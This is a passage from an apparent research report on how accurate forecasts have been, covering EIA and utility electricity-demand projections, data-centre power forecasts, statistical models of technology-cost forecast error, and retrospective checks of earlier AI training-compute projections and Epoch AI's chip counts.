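| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 32% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |

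The EIA overestimated coal and underestimated gas, wind and solar. These errors partly cancelled because the fuels together have to meet total demand, which was much easier to project. The 7.4% average also combines errors from short-term and long-term projections. The standard deviation of the errors in electricity sales, which measures how widely the errors scatter, was 1.6% one year after an edition's first projected year, 4.6% after five years, 8.6% after ten and 12.3% after fifteen.

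The direction of the error changed between editions. Projections in the mid-1990s editions were too low at first, and the 1995 edition's figure for 2007 was 11% below actual sales. The EIA then began projecting faster growth shortly before growth slowed. The 2002 edition projected sales of 4,916 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2020, 32% above the actual 3,718 TWh. The pandemic accounts for little of this error, because the same edition's projection for 2019 was 29% too high.

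Much of the error came from overestimating economic growth. The 2002 edition projected that economic output would grow 3.0% a year to 2020 and electricity sales 1.9%, or about 0.64% for each 1% of economic growth. Output actually grew 1.7% a year. At the same ratio, sales would have grown 1.1% a year, but they grew only 0.5%. Slower economic growth therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap. The rest arose because sales grew less than projected for each 1% of economic growth.

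The EIA's assumption that laws would stay the same also contributed to its overestimates of energy use, because new efficiency standards kept being introduced. The same assumption made the agency too pessimistic about renewables, because Congress kept extending their tax credits. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) gives similar reasons for the continued overestimates of energy consumption.

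The log error for the 2020 figure was −0.12 over 18 years, which is small compared with the errors for solar power or clock speed. But even a small percentage of a national grid's electricity is a lot for AI. One gigawatt running all year produces 8.76 TWh, so the EIA's overestimate of 1,198 TWh equals about 137 GW running continuously. Europe 2031 estimates that all the world's AI compute drew about 30 GW at the start of 2026.

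The latest *Annual Energy Outlook* from the EIA may still understate the uncertainty. REGlobal reports that its scenarios have US electricity use growing by between 0.9% and 1.6% a year until 2050, with data-centre servers a major cause. Projected use in the highest and lowest scenarios is less than 10% from the middle of the range in 2050, although the EIA's past errors had a standard deviation of 12% after only fifteen years. The EIA now calls its central scenario the "Counterfactual Baseline" instead of the reference case, and tells readers not to regard it as the most likely one.

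### Twelve utilities that expected growth

National totals can hide errors by individual utilities. A 2016 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, compared the plans that 12 utilities in the western United States wrote between 2003 and 2007 with actual demand up to 2014 (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*). Eleven of the 12 had overestimated growth in energy use. Forecasts ranged from 0.6% to 2.6% a year, and actual growth averaged close to zero. Public Service Company of New Mexico expected 2.2% a year, but its sales fell 1.4% a year. Only NorthWestern Energy's forecast was too low, at 0.6% against actual growth of 1.2%.

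The 2008 recession explains a good part of this, and nobody in 2005 could have been expected to predict when it would happen. But the utilities kept overestimating demand after it began, because they assumed that the economy would recover as quickly as it had from earlier recessions. Overestimated economic growth was a key reason for the errors, according to *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, the journal version of the study.

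Utilities with many industrial customers tended to make larger errors. Some utilities reported in their plans that companies tell them before opening a factory or using more power, but seldom before closing a factory or scaling it back. A forecaster who adds up what customers announce will therefore count most of the increases in demand but miss many of the closures and cutbacks.

Carvallo and colleagues also found that the power plants these utilities built or bought did not closely follow changes in demand. Some of the new capacity replaced about 2.5 GW of retiring plants. Their evidence suggests forecasts were only one influence on what utilities built, and possibly a weak one.

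### Half the grid for the internet

Some forecasts of computing's electricity use have also been too high. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of US electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within a decade.

Koomey, then at Berkeley Lab, and colleagues checked the calculation item by item and found the 8% figure about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had multiplied numbers of devices by assumed power draws, and their assumptions were mostly too high. For example, they assumed that a home computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, several times what typical machines used. Investment analysts and politicians repeated the claim anyway. *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts?* (Lawrence Berkeley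 National Laboratory, 2002) describes a 2002 article by Koomey and others on how energy analysts and the media had unwittingly spread inaccurate information.

Ten years after the *Forbes* article, total US electricity sales were only 9% higher than in 1999, and data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity.

Even a forecaster with the right starting figure could have gone badly wrong by assuming that electricity use grows in step with computing. In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Over the same years, the computing they did grew 6.5-fold. Scaling the 2010 figure by computing would have given about 1,260 TWh for 2018, about six times the paper's estimate.

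Processors became more efficient, and software let one server do the work of several half-idle ones. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to large data centres that used much less electricity for cooling. A company can make some of these gains only once.

The flat period then led forecasters to project too little growth. In 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020. It later estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018, and that they used 176 TWh in 2023.

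From 2010 to 2018, computing grew about 1.26-fold a year and the computing done per unit of electricity grew about 1.25-fold, so electricity use barely rose. According to Epoch AI, the stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the energy efficiency of chips has improved only 1.28-fold a year. At those rates, the electricity that AI chips need grows about 2.6-fold a year. Past efficiency gains are therefore a poor reason to dismiss today's forecasts of rising demand, though they still show why forecasts should account for efficiency.

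### Forecasts that now rise every year

By the late 2010s, grid operators had adjusted to flat demand. New England's operator expected energy use to fall 0.6% a year until 2026, and New York's also projected a decade of decline, Utility Dive reported. At PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, demand peaked at nearly 170 GW in 2008. It was down to 153 GW in 2024, according to the Ohio River Valley Institute's *Backing Into the Worst Possible Power System* (2025).

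Since then PJM's forecasts have risen, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the NERC fan. In 2022 PJM expected peak summer demand to grow 0.4% a year over the following decade. It raised this to 0.8% in 2023, 1.7% in 2024, 3.1% in 2025 and 3.6% in 2026. Nationally, the consultancy Grid Strategies found that utilities' forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand had risen from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in late 2025.

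Forecasters who keep revising their figures in the same direction are usually adjusting too slowly, as NERC's utilities did. If that is happening now, today's figures are still too low. But the utilities of the 1980s eventually cut their forecasts too far, and current forecasters could similarly raise theirs too far. PJM's 2026 forecast already lowered its figures for the next few years, partly because PJM had checked data-centre projects more strictly.

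Forecasts for data centres alone vary widely. In December 2024, Berkeley Lab projected that US data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 (an average of 37 to 66 GW), or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity. In April 2025, the IEA estimated that the world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024 and projected 945 TWh for 2030. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 TWh.

In January 2024, the IEA's central estimate was that data centres and cryptocurrency would use about 800 TWh in 2026, including about 160 TWh for cryptocurrency. Its 2025 projection put data centres alone at about 545 TWh in 2026. Adding the same 160 TWh for cryptocurrency gives about 705 TWh, so the IEA had in effect cut its estimate by about 12%.

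### One data centre in several queues

Utilities' forecasts depend partly on requests for grid connections, and a request costs a developer little compared with building a data centre. A developer who wants power quickly may apply to several utilities for the same project and build wherever the connection comes first.

A hypothetical developer needs 500 MW and applies to four utilities for the full amount. Each utility judges the project 40% likely and adds 200 MW to its forecast. Together, the forecasts include 800 MW for a project that will use at most 500 MW. None of the utilities has made an obvious mistake, because none can see the other applications. If the data centre opens and uses an average of 60% of the power it requested, its average load will be 300 MW, compared with 2,000 MW in total requests.

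In late 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had more than 200 GW of requests from large customers, mostly data centres, on a grid whose record peak was about 85 GW. In spring 2025, figures from Texas utilities had implied a peak of 218 GW in 2031. ERCOT cut this to 145 GW by assuming that projects would start late and that data centres would draw only about half of the power they requested, as they had in the past.

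Ohio provides the best test of how serious the requests are. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Its queue then fell by more than half, from 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the projects that left may have been real projects that went elsewhere, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the queue was duplicates.

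Demand forecasts can also be checked against chip supply. In 2025 the consultancy London Economics calculated that the data-centre growth in US utilities' forecasts would require about 90% of the world's new AI chips through 2030, although the United States had been buying less than half. The consultancy was working for an environmental group that opposes new gas plants, but anyone can repeat the comparison with other chip projections.

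### Who gains from a high forecast

Utilities have reasons to prefer a high forecast to a low one. US regulators generally let them earn a fixed rate of return on the money they invest in power stations and lines. A utility that expects more demand can justify investing more, and its customers pay for it. Managers also get more blame for a blackout than for a spare power station.

The incentive to forecast high can reverse when a utility risks paying for its own mistakes. After the overbuilding of the 1970s, state regulators could refuse to let utilities charge customers for unneeded plants. In one calculation by Kaufman and colleagues, a typical utility could not pay its creditors if it was barred from charging customers for its newest plant. Hudson writes that by the early 1990s many utilities had reasons to keep their forecasts low, so that regulators would not press them to commit to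 large plants. This fits the change in forecasts from much too high to slightly too low, but doesn't prove that incentives caused it.

Developers and utilities lose little by overestimating data centre demand when their contract leaves other customers with the financial risk. Both have a reason to forecast accurately if the developer must pay for the connection whether or not it uses the power, as in Ohio.

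### What utilities have connected so far

Actual growth is substantial but much slower than the queues suggest. In Virginia, Dominion connected about 1 GW of data-centre capacity in 2024 and had about 40 GW at some stage of contract at the end of that year.

National electricity use grew 2.1% a year on average over the past five years, after 15 years of almost no growth. In June 2026 the EIA forecast an increase from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to 4,397 TWh in 2027, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). Average demand would therefore rise by 23 GW in two years across all uses, including electric cars and heating. The 2027 figure was 16 TWh higher than in the previous forecast, which Reuters reported in April.

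A modest rise in national demand can still cause severe local shortages. Lawrie (2025), in *Planning for new loads*, describes the new demand as clustered, so a few regions must absorb most of it. But Lawrie also describes it as controllable. A data centre that can reduce its use for a few hours on the hottest days adds less to the peak that utilities have to build for.

### Why demand is a poor measure of supply

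A load forecast estimates how much electricity customers will use at the prices the forecaster expects, not how much suppliers could provide if AI developers were willing to pay for it. These amounts can differ by a large factor, because utilities do not build power stations they expect to stand idle.

Slow growth in US electricity sales after 2007 is weak evidence of how fast the country could expand supply. Sales were 3,765 TWh in 2007 and 3,795 TWh in 2021. But in 1973, when utilities still expected demand to double every ten years, they added 41 GW of capacity, a tenth of what they had. Permits and equipment may be harder to get today, so the country might not be able to repeat that rate.

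Load forecasts also leave out some supply. A developer who installs gas turbines beside a data centre may never ask the utility for that power, so the utility's forecast may not include it.

AI developers are also more willing to pay high prices for electricity than the customers in most utility forecasts, who would use less if it became much more expensive. At the price Dean assumed, the H100s that one gigawatt can host cost about $16 billion, while a gas-fired power station of the same size costs perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion. A developer could pay twice the usual price for the power station and raise the combined bill by less than a fifth.

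Demand forecasts can also lead to overestimates of supply. A projection that counted the 200 GW of requests in Texas as available power would be far too high, because the requests were not matched by 200 GW of power stations.

Some load forecasts are also circular. Berkeley Lab calculates data centres' electricity use from shipments of servers and chips, and much of the width of its 2028 range comes from different assumptions about those shipments. An analyst who uses that range to estimate how many chips the grid can support will partly get back the number of chips Berkeley Lab assumed.

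## How large are technology forecast errors, and do simple trends beat experts?

Some of the roadmaps, solar projections and load forecasts are well known because they failed so badly, so they are a poor guide to the likely error of an ordinary forecast. Several research groups have studied forecast errors statistically, either by testing the same few forecasting rules on dozens of technologies or by scoring decades of old forecasts together.

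### Moore's law and Wright's law as forecasting rules

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for predicting inflation-adjusted unit costs on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. Under Moore's law, in the general form used here, the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, instead has the cost falling by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

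The researchers tested each rule by hindcasting. They fitted it to the data available by some past year, then used it to forecast later costs that they already knew. They dropped a rule by the economist William Nordhaus that combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but gave large and erratic errors on new data, a sign of overfitting.

The other five rules produced 37,745 errors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The typical error grew at about the same rate under every rule. Judging from the published coefficients, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules, so knowing how erratic a technology has been helps a forecaster more than choosing the best rule.

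The two laws forecast about equally well because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology. When production grows by a steady percentage, each doubling takes the same time, so both laws give the same forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found that the laws performed about equally well across 51 products. They showed that Wright's law can forecast better only if production growth fluctuates a great deal, which it seldom did in their data.

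To project compute supply with Wright's law, we would need to know how many chips companies will make, which is most of what we are trying to project, whereas Moore's law needs only the date. Lafond and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by using actual future production. Wright's law is more useful for conditional questions, such as how much cheaper computing would become if AI companies doubled their orders. Even then, it works only if higher production causes costs to fall, and the two are linked partly because lower prices make customers buy more.

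### How errors grow with time

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) turns Moore's law into a forecast with probabilities. It models the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year's change is a fixed trend (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year, progress continues from the worse level and does not return to the old trend line.

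A forecaster who averages past yearly changes and extends that average into the future should expect an error with this variance:

error variance ≈ K² × (t + t²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks in natural logarithms, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first part, K² × t, comes from t years of new shocks. The second part comes from error in the estimated trend. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the same error recurs in each of the t years, which multiplies the variance by t².

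Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. However, the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks tend to come in runs, with one fast year following another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, a single error distribution fitted the pooled forecasts well.

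Forecasts improved as the researchers used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tried in their main comparison. This suggests that the trends were fairly stable, because otherwise the older data would have made the forecasts worse. The researchers found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but at the longest horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast.

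*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) applies a similar test to wind turbines, using five-year windows and a random-walk version of Wright's law. Nearly all the results fell within the model's 95% range. But a version with local instead of global learning also passed the test, so a model's error bars can be the right size even if its explanation is wrong.

### A prediction interval for AI compute

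Suppose new AI capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, K is 0.4, and a forecaster uses data on four yearly changes to project four years ahead. The central projection is 2.5⁴, or about 39 times today's yearly additions. The variance is 0.4² × (4 + 16/4) = 1.28, so the standard deviation is 1.13.

Under a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, which here is 1.86 in natural log units. Since e^1.86 is 6.4, the interval runs from 39/6.4 to 39 × 6.4, or from about 6 to 250 times today's additions. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a factor of 6.4 in either direction equals about two years of growth.

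This assumes that the forecaster knows K. If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same four changes, the right multiplier is 2.35, from the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The factor then rises to 14, and the interval runs from about 3 to 560.

The result depends heavily on K, and the record for AI chips is too short to determine K. The next table applies values of K from Farmer and Lafond's data to the same four-year forecast.

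| K | Basis | Standard deviation | 90% factor either way | With small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Transistor costs | 0.68 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.38 | DRAM costs | 1.07 | 5.9 | 13 |
| 0.40 | The example above | 1.13 | 6.4 | 14 |
| 0.48 | Curved fit across technologies | 1.35 | 9.1 | 24 |
| 0.72 | Straight-line fit across technologies | 2.03 | 28 | 120 |

The last two rows use Farmer and Lafond's observation that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Their straight-line fit is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly improvement in logarithms. Growth of 2.5-fold is 0.92 in logarithms, faster than anything in their sample, so both fits are extrapolations. The nearest case is DNA sequencing, which improved by 0.84 a year and had a K of 0.83.

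Epoch AI's growth rates for new AI capacity are about 6-fold for 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since. Counting three later years at 2.5-fold gives a K of 0.44, which is a crude check on the guess of 0.4. All of the 0.44 comes from the 2023 surge, and using a single average for the later years hides any variation among them. Still, 0.4 looks like a reasonable guess, and perhaps a low one.

Half of the variance in the example comes from future shocks and half from the poorly known trend. With 16 past changes instead of four, the factor of 6.4 would fall to 4.4. The data from 2023 show how much one year can change a projection based on a short record. A forecaster who averaged all four years, including the 6-fold one, would project 94-fold growth instead of 39-fold. Runs of good and bad years add to the uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond's approximate formula for correlated shocks raises the factor from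 6.4 to about 10 before any small-sample correction.

Epoch AI's 2024 study gave an 80% interval of 20 to 400 million H100e for a training run in 2030, with a median near 100 million, so the limits were a factor of four or five from the median. With K at 0.4, the formula's 80% limits six years ahead are a factor of 7 from the central forecast if the forecaster has data on four past changes, and a factor of 4 if there are 16. Epoch AI's range is therefore about as wide as the formula would give someone with a long and stable record, although it also has to cover uncertainty about one developer's share. Enverus's range for AI chip output in 2030 is much narrower, at 18 to 35 GW, with both limits within a factor of 1.4 of its central figure of 25 GW. Even with the low K of transistors, the formula gives a 90% factor of about 3 for four years.

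The example is about new capacity added worldwide. The total stock of compute changes more smoothly than new capacity does, so its K should be smaller. Forecasts of one developer's compute or of the largest training run need extra variance, unless the developer's share and choices happen to offset changes in world supply.

### Intervals from an agency's own past errors

A forecaster with a long track record can measure its past errors directly instead of modeling them. The US National Hurricane Center draws the "cone of uncertainty" around a storm's predicted path this way. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) does the same for 18 quantities in the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook*, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales.

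They grouped the errors by how many years ahead each projection looked, then placed a distribution with the same spread around later projections. They tested four versions on the editions from 2003 to 2014, using only errors known at the time. Distributions scored better for being both narrow and accurate. A normal distribution centred on the EIA's projection, with the standard deviation of past errors, scored best for nine of the 18 quantities.

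The EIA's own high and low scenarios did much worse. On average, only 14% of outcomes fell between them, though the EIA did not attach a probability to that range.

Kaack and colleagues also tried shifting each projection by the median of its past errors. This made the forecast worse for most quantities, because the errors were not consistently in one direction, as with the utilities' demand forecasts. Past errors were more useful for setting the width of a forecast range than for shifting its centre.

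The EIA did worse against a forecast that every quantity would stay at its latest value, which beat the agency's projections for 10 of the 18 quantities. The test years favoured that rule because several trends, including electricity sales, flattened in that decade. Applying the same rule to yearly solar additions would have repeated the IEA's mistake. Forecasters who use a simple rule therefore still have to decide beforehand whether to assume steady growth or no growth.

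AI compute forecasters do not have three decades of past forecast errors to work from. For such cases, Kaack and colleagues suggest estimating the likely error from how much the quantity itself has varied over intervals of the same length as the forecast. This method ranked first for three quantities and second for eight. The worked example above applies a similar idea to even less historical data.

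### Trends against experts

The most direct test of trends against experts is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021). It checks two kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019: expert elicitations, in which specialists give a range of future values with probabilities attached, and forecasts from four models based on either Moore's law or Wright's law.

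CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the only six technologies with suitable data: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

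But for five of the six technologies, both experts and models overestimated future costs. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors had a shared cause, and the six technologies provide less evidence than six independent tests would. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. The longest forecasts covered only ten years.

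Other surveys of energy experts have erred in the same direction. *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* reports that wind costs fell much faster from 2015 to 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected 2050 costs to be half what the earlier survey had predicted. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* notes that a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for truck batteries pointed to about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a level that battery packs had reached by 2024. The paper's own experience curve projects $27 for 2050. That curve fits past prices very closely, but the Nordhaus rule did too, and it failed on new data.

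Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. Overconfidence may be the more general weakness. Meng and colleagues compared expert and model forecasts for 2030 across ten technologies, and the experts generally gave narrower ranges.

Forecasts of AI software progress show a similar gap. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's 2023 model with forecasts from a tournament. Epoch AI's 80% interval for algorithmic progress was 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 90% interval of 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold for 2024 to 2030, and its experts gave 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's newer best guess is tenfold, with a lower bound of 2-fold. That estimate also counts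 gains from better data, and the forecast period has years left, but so far the tournament's ranges look too low and too narrow.

Adding information to a trend does not always improve forecasts either. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tries to predict when the best performance in a technology will advance. In most of the 19 test years, a model that used four measures of past advances ranked the chances of an advance more accurately than a model that also used 20 indicators about products on the market. Advances that the larger model rated as highly likely also happened less often than it predicted.

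Some complex methods have beaten simpler ones. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a model of interacting technologies that predicted the performance of passenger aircraft in 2016 better than Moore's law did, and a neural network that beat standard statistical methods on its test data. Both results come from single cases, and researchers proposing a new method have reason to publish the case where it wins, so these results are weaker evidence than one pooled over 50 technologies.

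Experts may do better when researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of asking for a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project needs customising. The researchers then used past data on similar technologies to turn the answers into rates of cost decline. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. A compute forecaster could likewise ask a packaging engineer how long a new production line takes to install, then use a model to convert the answer into world supply.

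### From unit costs to quantities built

Apart from the work on the EIA, most of these tests concern unit cost. A compute projection also needs the number of units, which depends on budgets, permits and customers as well as engineering. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* describes the spread of small-scale technologies such as solar panels and heat pumps as particularly hard to project, especially in the early years when data are scarce. Nagy and colleagues found that production tends to grow exponentially, which is encouraging for trend forecasts, but they fitted those curves to past data and did not test forecasts of production. Cumulative totals also look smoother than yearly output, so the trend may be less regular for AI capacity added each year than for total installed capacity.

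The samples also favour technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, and production in their sample seldom fell by much. A technology like the 450 mm wafer leaves no such record. Farmer and Lafond then removed the 13 technologies without significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They judged improvement from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their error sizes therefore apply to technologies that keep improving, and a forecaster cannot be certain that AI compute will be one of them.

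A random walk has no ceiling and assumes roughly steady growth, but real progress can come in steps. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found six waves in the transistor density of Intel's processors between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly changed for at least three. A forecaster with four years of data from the steep part would have projected growth of about 47% a year, but a tenfold rise over the whole nine-year cycle averages 29%. Four years of data from the start of the steep part of AI's growth could mislead forecasters in the same way.

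The choice of model adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, even with the same learning rate, projections for electrolysers differ materially depending on whether the model assumes that learning spreads between countries and between designs. For compute, the equivalent question is whether Google's experience with TPUs makes Nvidia's chips cheaper.

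Clock speed shows roughly how well the formula handles a physical limit. The 2001 ITRS's projection of 17-fold growth over 15 years was about seven times too high. If K comes from the straight-line fit (0.16) and the forecaster has 15 past changes, the standard deviation is about 0.9, and the error was 2.2 times that. The outcome would have fallen outside a 90% interval, though not by a huge margin. The formula would also have given equal probability to outcomes seven times below and seven times above the projection, although the known physical limits gave reason to expect only a shortfall.

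## How have earlier projections of AI compute fared?

Analysts have published projections of AI compute only since about 2018, so there are few to evaluate. The early ones projected the size of the largest training run. Forecasts of the world's compute stock came later, and most of the data needed to check them appeared only in 2026.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Their data covered a more than 300,000-fold increase, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in October 2017.

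Amodei and Hernandez did not predict how long the trend would last. They gave reasons it could continue, such as new chips designed for AI, and thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

Two months later Ryan Carey, writing for the research project AI Impacts, worked out what the trend would cost. Chips were improving much more slowly than training runs were growing, so developers would have to spend ten times as much every 1.1 to 1.4 years to sustain the trend. Carey concluded that it could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

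The trend had already ended. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6×10²³ FLOP and GPT-3, published in May 2020, used 3.1×10²³. The largest run had roughly doubled in 31 months, when the trend implied growth of more than 500-fold. Carey was right that the trend could not last but overestimated how long it would continue. Part of the problem was that the data ended with an unusually large run, which made recent growth look faster than it was.

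### Cotra's two errors that cancelled

In a 2020 report on biological anchors, Cotra used spending and hardware prices to project the compute of the largest training run. Cotra assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, capped at 1% of the largest country's output. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumed that this would double every 2.5 years, to 4×10¹⁷ in 2025.

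Multiplying the two figures for 2025 gives a run of 4×10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5×10²⁶.

Cotra's compute projection was more accurate than its assumptions about spending and compute per dollar, because the errors in the two offset each other. Epoch AI's 2023 model estimated that a dollar already bought 4×10¹⁷ FLOP, two years earlier than Cotra projected. Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars by Epoch AI's estimate, so spending was half of what Cotra assumed and each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 1997 forecast of transistor counts was fairly accurate for a similar reason.

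### A slowdown that CSET saw coming

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the growth in compute OpenAI had described would soon slow or had already slowed. If it continued, they argued, a single training run would cost more than US GDP within a few years. They also pointed to the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating very large numbers of processors. They expected further progress to depend more on better algorithms and less on additional compute.

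They were right that growth of 11.5-fold a year was over, but growth remained very fast. The largest language model at the time, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia, had used about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2021. Less than four years later, Grok 4 used 500 times as much, which is growth of about 5-fold a year.

The obstacles Lohn and Musser named were real, but companies spent enough to delay them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute Nvidia and Google added each quarter rose about 35-fold from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025. A policymaker who stopped tracking compute because of the CSET report would have done so just before the largest expansion of chip supply so far.

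### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

In March 2022, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, whose group became Epoch AI, published a projection based on a larger dataset of models. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, a roughly fourfold increase each year. They assumed this growth rate would continue for another 8 to 18 years before falling back to roughly the pace of Moore's law.

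Later measurements have mostly been close to that rate or a little above it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI paper, reports that compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4-fold to 6-fold.

The largest known training run is now probably GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations, 50 million times as many as for GPT-1 in 2018. That is about 9×10²⁶ FLOP, almost twice Grok 4's total.

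The next table extends OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero, and the 2022 projection from Megatron-Turing NLG, to the dates of these two runs.

| Projection | Largest run in July 2025 (FLOP) | Log error | Largest run in October 2026 (FLOP) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended | 3×10³¹ | −4.7 | 6×10³² | −5.8 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 4×10²⁶ | +0.1 | 7.5×10²⁶ | +0.1 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022 | 1.8×10²⁶ | +0.4 | 1.0×10²⁷ | −0.1 |

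The first row shows what happens when a forecaster extends five years of very fast growth by another nine. It is hardly a fair test of Amodei and Hernandez, who never projected that far. The CSET report has no row because it gave no later growth rate, so any rate from 10-fold a year to zero would have been consistent with it.

The 2022 projection was too low by a factor of almost three in mid-2025, when Grok 4 was well above the trend line. It was almost exactly right 15 months later because the largest training run had grown slowly enough for the line to catch up.

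### How Epoch AI counts chips that companies do not report

AI 2027 also forecast the world's compute stock, and checking that forecast requires a count of the chips. The most detailed public count, from Epoch AI, is itself an estimate.

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from revenue for Nvidia, which supplied about 60% of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2025. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from what it calls compute. Epoch AI removes 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, then uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide the rest among chip models. The H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, made up about 80%. Epoch AI then divides the revenue by an average price, which it puts between $25,000 and $32,000 for 2024.

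At a middle price of about $28,200, this gives roughly 2.8 million chips. The lowest price gives 3.2 million and the highest 2.5 million, so uncertainty about price alone could change the estimate by more than 10% in either direction.

Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. Each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so adopting Huang's figures would add around 0.9 million H100e, or about 5% of the stock. Epoch AI considered this close enough and left the difference unresolved.

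There is less evidence for other companies. Google buys most of its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, with a note in the data that the intervals shouldn't be taken "too literally". Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon, which made about a tenth of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2025.

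Adding up many uncertain estimates usually makes the total more reliable, because the errors partly cancel. They cancel less here, since a wrong price for the H100 shifts every quarter's estimate in the same direction. Such an error would change the estimated stock but have little effect on its growth rate.

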